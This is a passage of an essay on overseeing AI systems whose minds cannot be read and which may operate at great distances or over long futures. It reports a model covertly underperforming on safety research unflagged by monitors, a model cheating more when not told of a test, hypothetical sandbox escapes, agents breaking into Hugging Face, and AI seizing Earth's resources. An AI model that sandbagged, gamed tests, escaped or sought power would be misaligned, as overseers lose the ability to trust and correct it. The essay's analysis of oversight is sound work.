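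Motives are harder to establish than conduct. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities. According to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. In the sessions where researchers had first noticed the underperformance, Astra's written reasoning mostly contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence of a strategy and thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly.

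The two explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. A model that is uneasy about suspicious tasks should improve when someone explains what the work is for, while one that wants to hold back safety research should not. Either motive would affect the model's behaviour in many situations, so overseers can investigate it with more experiments. They need test situations that the model cannot distinguish from real ones, but they don't need to know whether unease feels like anything to the model.

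### Living with minds that nobody can read

According to the everyday-minds reply, people can live safely with AI systems without seeing into their minds, because they already live that way with each other. Trust doesn't require mind-reading, but people tolerate each other's privacy under particular conditions, and AI systems meet some of those conditions better than others.

| Condition | Among people | With AI systems |
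|---|---|---|
| Shared nature | Your own reactions are a rough guide to mine | Mostly missing |
| Limited power | One dishonest person can do only so much | Depends on what people let the systems do |
| Long acquaintance | Character shows over years and changes slowly | Short, and each new version may differ |
| Punishment | Most people fear prison or disgrace | Developers can retrain a system, but fear may play no part |

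People can infer what they cannot see in each other's minds because they share a nature. Herrmann and Levinstein note that language models don't share our kind of brain or our evolutionary history. The models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This makes them easy to talk to and may have given them some human habits of thought, but it also makes them seem more familiar than the evidence justifies.

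A manager who has worked with someone for ten years has evidence about that same person, but ten years of experience with AI systems helps less because it is mostly experience of models that nobody uses any more. Newer models can behave differently. Astra's poor work on safety tasks did not appear in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only four days before Fable 5.2 responded so strongly to being told of a test, peralice had published evidence that models often go on cheating when a test is obvious.

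Punishment deters people because they expect to live with the consequences. Retraining instead changes the offender, and Christiano warned that it may teach a model to hide its conduct better. The threat of retraining might influence a model that cares about keeping its present aims, but such a model also has the most reason to deceive its trainers.

AI systems are easier to study than people in some ways. Investigators can put a model through the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, and read every signal inside it while it decides, neither of which is possible with Alice. AISI did some of this when it recreated the July attack. If a disposition shows up in situations that investigators can stage convincingly, they may come to know a model better in that respect than they know most of their colleagues.

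Overseers have the most influence over how much power an AI system has. A bank lets a new clerk handle cash before anyone knows his character, because he can steal only what is in the drawer and somebody counts it in the evening. An AI system with narrow permissions and independent checks on its work can earn trust in the same way, and here the everyday-minds reply is right. The reply fails for systems that run as thousands of copies with the same dispositions, because every copy shares the same flaws. The agents on OpenAI's message board also showed that copies can organise. An AI system may also be able to persuade the people who set its limits to relax them.

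## Distant space and the far future

An AI system running a mine on Mars or a settlement at another star would be harder to check than one on Earth, because no message travels faster than light. Beyond a certain distance, nobody on Earth will ever receive news of what is happening today. A sceptic may give the no-contact reply, that what no measurement can reach cannot affect us and is therefore harmless. Whether the sceptic is right depends on how far away the place is and on whom "us" includes.

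### Late news and later replies

Suppose an AI system does something forbidden d light years from Earth. The news takes d years to reach Earth at the speed of light, and an order to stop takes another d years to get back, so the order arrives at least 2d years after the act, and later if people take time to decide. The order works only if something there obeys it. If overseers have to send a ship instead, a ship travelling at half the speed of light arrives at least 3d years after the act.

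The rule does not hold for very distant galaxies, because space expands while their light travels. The last two rows of the table are calculated with the cosmic model in Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), and the others use standard distances.

| Place | News reaches Earth after | An order arrives, counting from the act, after at least |
|---|---|---|
| Mars, 3 to 22 light minutes away | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
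| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, 4.2 light years away | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |
| A galaxy now 10 billion light years away | About 16 billion years | Never |
| A galaxy now 20 billion light years away | Never | Never |

The communication delay between Earth and Mars is a nuisance. According to *ai in orbit*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, NASA's Perseverance rover already makes 88 per cent of its driving decisions itself, and its controllers can still correct it the same day. At the nearest star, the longer delay could determine who controls an AI-run settlement. If the settlement's industry doubled every year, it would be about 19 times as large when people on Earth heard of a problem as when the problem began, and about 360 times as large when their first order arrived.

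People might also get little warning of anything travelling towards Earth. Ships launched from d light-years away at a fraction f of the speed of light arrive after d/f years. Light from their launch arrives after d years, which leaves d/f − d years to prepare. From Proxima Centauri, that is about four years at half the speed of light, but less than six months at nine-tenths. Ord applies the same reasoning to an alien civilisation, which would already be halfway here when astronomers first saw it if it expanded at half the speed of light. It could also delay all visible activity in each galaxy it settled, so that nobody would detect it until it reached their own. His argument doesn't depend on the settlers being aliens, so it applies equally to AI systems that once left Earth.

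Much of space is close enough for ordinary oversight. Light reaches low orbit in a few thousandths of a second and the Moon in 1.3 seconds. Leicht, in *escape velocity*, describes plans by Google, SpaceX and others to put AI data centres into orbit. If nobody inspected such a data centre, its computations would be unmonitored, as they would be in an uninspected data centre on Earth. Often the obstacle is that nobody is responsible for inspecting the place. *Space AI* (2025) lists as open questions which laws govern an AI system on the Moon and who would regulate the autonomous systems of a multinational settlement on Mars.

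### Where contact ends

Gravity holds our galaxy together with 54 others in what astronomers call the Local Group. The space between this group and all the others is expanding, and in the standard cosmological model a constant "dark energy" makes the expansion accelerate. In the long run, distances between groups double every 12 billion years.

Let a(t) be the size of such distances at time t compared with today. Light that travels for a short time dt crosses c·dt of space, which is only c·dt/a(t) on a map drawn at today's scale. Adding up these steps gives the total distance on the map. If distances were already doubling every 12 billion years, a signal sent now would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in its first 12 billion years, then half the previous distance in each 12 billion years after that. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. Ord gets a slightly smaller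 limit, 16.5 billion light years, because space is currently growing at a somewhat faster proportional rate than it will later.

| Region around Earth | Radius today, in billions of light years | What is possible within it |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 8.2 | A signal could go there and come back |
| Affectable universe | 16.5 | A signal sent now could arrive, and news of today's events there could reach Earth |
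| Observable universe | 46.4 | Some light that left since the Big Bang has had time to reach us |
| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | Someone who waited here for ever would see its early history |
| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | Travellers from Earth could see its early history |

Light that set out at the Big Bang has covered 46.4 billion light years on the map and can cover another 16.5 billion, for a total of 62.9 billion. A traveller who first moved 16.5 billion light years could see 62.9 billion light years further, or 79.4 billion from the starting point. The galaxy in the fourth row of the earlier table is between 8.2 and 16.5 billion light years away. A signal sent from it now will reach us, but our reply will never reach it, because by then light will be able to cover too little of the map.

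People can see many galaxies that they can never influence, because the light now arriving left long ago. They can still affect fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. Of these roughly 20 billion galaxies, about three move out of reach each year, and in around 150 billion years only the Local Group will remain within reach. Krauss and Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the boundaries of empirical knowledge keep shrinking in such a universe.

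*Cosmology as Representation* (2026) points out that limits of this kind come from the observer's position in space and time, so a more sensitive detector cannot remove them. Adding sensors therefore cannot bring these places under oversight, provided the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord's limits depend on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The standard cosmological model sets w at −1. For values from −1 up to −1/3, there is still a last reachable galaxy, but above −1/3 a signal could eventually reach any galaxy.

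Astronomers disagree about whether dark energy is constant. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) reports that the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps distant galaxies, has contributed to evidence of more than three standard deviations that dark energy is changing. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found compelling evidence that it is decaying, and in one model the data favoured a future that might end in collapse. In November 2025 another group suggested that the expansion of the universe was already slowing. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) describes a newer analysis that finds the expansion still accelerating and traces the contrary result to a possible misunderstanding. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, has since quoted Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer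 Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. A claim that a galaxy is isolated for good is therefore a forecast about the next hundred billion years.

### The photon and the colony ship

In Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, someone sends a photon towards an empty region between clusters of galaxies. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, the photon will eventually be so far away that nobody on Earth could interact with it, even in principle. Yudkowsky argues that people should not then believe it has vanished. Its disappearance would violate the conservation of energy, and would somehow have to happen just when people lost the ability to interact with it.

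He supports this with a measure of simplicity. Suppose the equations of a theory take 100 bits to write down. There are 2¹⁰⁰ messages of that length, so before any evidence, each should get a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Another billion galaxies that obey the same equations do not lengthen the message, so they do not make the theory less probable. But if a rule that photons vanish once they are out of reach added 20 bits, the theory that included it would start out about a million times less probable, and no observation could ever offset that.

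Yudkowsky calls the photon an implied invisible because its survival follows from equations that people have tested and therefore believe. If someone claimed for no reason that the photon hit a speck of dust on the way, the collision would be an additional invisible, an event that no tested law implies. He recommends leaving the probability of such claims where it was before anyone made them, and usually ignoring them.

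Overseers can sort their suspicions about hidden AI projects in the same way. Suppose developers record 1,000 runs in which a model faces an impossible task and has an unguarded way out of its sandbox, and it escapes in 300 of them. If they then put the same model in the same situation on a remote machine that keeps no records, the probability of an escape is about 30 per cent. This is an implied belief, even though nobody will see the run. The 1,000 runs don't support the further claim that the model used its freedom to build a weapons factory inside an asteroid. Such a factory would also have to obey tested physical laws. It would need materials and power and would give off heat, so an overseer could say what evidence to look for if it were nearby.

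Unlike a photon, an AI model may behave differently when nobody is watching. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far more often when its prompt did not mention a benchmark, so overseers need records of how a model behaved when it had no reason to suspect a test. They also need the model to stay the same, because one that kept learning during a forty-year voyage might have very little in common with the one its developers tested.

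Yudkowsky admits that his rule could in theory fail in exotic cases. In his example, undetectable demons will torture an unimaginably large number of victims, somewhere nobody can check, if you say a certain word. Even a tiny probability of this seems to matter because the stakes are so large. Some sceptics see the fear of hidden AI influence as a similar threat. Their criticism is fair for the asteroid factory but not for the escapes, because the rate of escapes has been measured.

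In his other example, a spaceship could travel at nearly the speed of light to a supercluster so distant that no message could ever come back once the ship had founded a colony. People on Earth would have to decide whether to build the ship purely for the good of the colonists. That decision would make no sense if things they can never observe did not exist.

### What the no-contact reply gets right

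If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, an AI system in a galaxy 20 billion light years away cannot take control of anything on Earth from now on, however capable it is. The no-contact reply therefore correctly answers worries about such a system's power over people here. If people travel, the reply requires a larger distance, because two parties less than 33 billion light years apart, twice the radius of the affectable universe, could still meet somewhere between them.

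Ord sees an advantage in isolation. A war or a dangerous ideology can spread between groups of galaxies while they can still reach each other, but once they have lost contact, a disaster in one can't affect the others.

But no AI system that people have built is anywhere near such a place. One that left Earth tomorrow at almost the speed of light would travel for nearly 12 billion years before it passed the round-trip limit, and until then it or its messages could come back. Everything it did on the way would happen in regions from which news arrives late. The reply is wrong about those regions, because what people cannot yet measure can still affect them later. This is true even of a region that later loses contact, since ships and signals that left in time keep arriving.

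An AI system that wanted distant galaxies for itself would also have to start on Earth. It would need factories, energy and launch sites, all of which people already use. It could therefore have a reason to take control of the Earth first, even if humans could never observe the galaxies it wanted.

The reply also relies on the assumption that people care only about what happens to them. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, notes that isolation would contain a catastrophe in one galaxy but would not prevent suffering there. Caleb Peppiatt, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, argues in his 2026 book *The Case Against The Stars* that nobody should begin an irreversible settlement of space until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. He counts launching self-replicating probes, or colonies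 that can expand on their own, as beginning such a settlement. Launching them would still be a choice even if claims about such distant suffering were meaningless, as a positivist might say.

None of this applies to places that people could check but don't. Agents broke into Hugging Face from computers that OpenAI owned, and distance doesn't separate an unread log on such a computer from anyone it might affect.

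### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

The far future is out of reach in a different way. Someone who approves a plan in 2026 cannot observe its effects in 2126, and the people who can observe them then cannot send back even a late reply. Yet almost everything done now can affect those people. A galaxy beyond the horizon can be unobservable and harmless to us, but decisions made now may harm people in a future that nobody can yet observe, including the deciders themselves when they are older.

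Developers might train a model on short forecasts and hope it can also make long ones, though Christiano did not know whether this would work. He thought it might if the simplest model that predicted tomorrow was a fully accurate physical simulation, since the same simulation could run for longer. A model that had only learned which patterns tend to follow which might score equally well on predicting tomorrow but fail badly over a century. Even a good simulation loses accuracy where small errors grow. If errors double every two days, an error of 0.1 per cent becomes about 3 per cent after ten days and 100 per cent after twenty.

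Developers can test some long-range forecasting on past events. They could train a model only on records from before 1990, ask it about 2020, and check the answers immediately. They would have to keep every later document out of the training data, or the model could reproduce what happened instead of predicting it. The results would be evidence only for a future that resembles the past in the relevant ways, which is doubtful if AI systems come to do most of the world's research.

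AI systems may learn to carry out long plans before anyone can check long-range forecasts. James Tillman, in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter (2026), distinguishes models that stop improving once they use as much computing power on a task as they did in training from models that keep improving well beyond that point. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained with 1,600 simulations per move but could improve with far more in a match. Tillman thinks language models have begun to do something similar only in the past year or so, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects the largest gains where a model can recognise small steps of progress, as in mathematics or hacking. He also discusses the possibility that a model trained mostly on short tasks learns to act well on long ones. Neither ability would show that a model's predictions about 2126 were right, and a plan that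 takes a century has few small steps that anyone can score.

Under Christiano's idea of strategy-stealing, people can avoid long forecasts by asking each year which plan would leave them in a strong position the next year. This works only if they can tell whether they are really in control.

### Rules for AI systems that leave Earth

People may not be able to revisit a decision to settle other stars, because a self-replicating probe can build more probes before anyone hears from it. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites an estimate by the physicist Frank Tipler that such probes could search the whole Galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. In 1980 Tipler warned that the program controlling a probe would have to be so intelligent that it might "go into business for itself".

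Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that the danger grows with the number of settlements. Physics may permit accidents or weapons that could destroy a galaxy, such as vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space spreads and destroys all matter in its path. If each of three million independent settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one would cause it would be about 95 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether such disasters are possible.

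Punishment for violations in distant space would come too late. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth, who devotes resources to something Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, while Andy promises to run digital copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before he finds out. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI system powerful enough to overrule everyone in the new settlement. It would audit large computers and factories, and stop the settlers from seizing others' territory, creating suffering on a vast scale or endangering other galaxies. It would also let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise the settlers would govern themselves.

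A nightwatchman would turn many inaccessible events into monitored ones, since it would be close enough to avoid the light delay. But people on Earth would have to trust it completely and could not observe it in time to correct it. Any new rules they sent would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. They could test its behaviour before launch, but Friedl and colleagues' theorems apply to it as they do to the AI in the vault, and no test can show how it would use its power once it had a star system to itself. Forethought hopes that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal if they could not.

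Forethought also worries about making a bad set of rules permanent, and about flaws that all the nightwatchmen share. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. With 100 independent designs, a universal failure is practically impossible, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one design is flawed. Using many designs is better if a flawed nightwatchman can ruin only its own star system, but worse if it can destroy all the others.

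The Outer Space Treaty, discussed in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023), requires states to oversee space missions by non-government organisations. Distance will make this duty hard to perform. If a state licensed a private mission to Proxima Centauri, it would wait eight and a half years for the answer to each question it asked.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes agreeing on rules before they seem urgent. Governments could ban owning or using resources in space, or require United Nations approval for it. Such rules might take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's, which could make them easier to accept now. *how to make the future better* suggests that interest has been lacking so far because those responsible think very rapid expansion into space is vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

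For now, every probe has to leave from Earth, where inspectors can open it. A podcast episode in Forethought's newsletter discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. Inspection would then be cheap because there would be so few launch sites to watch, but one country, and largely one company, would decide whether to let inspectors in.
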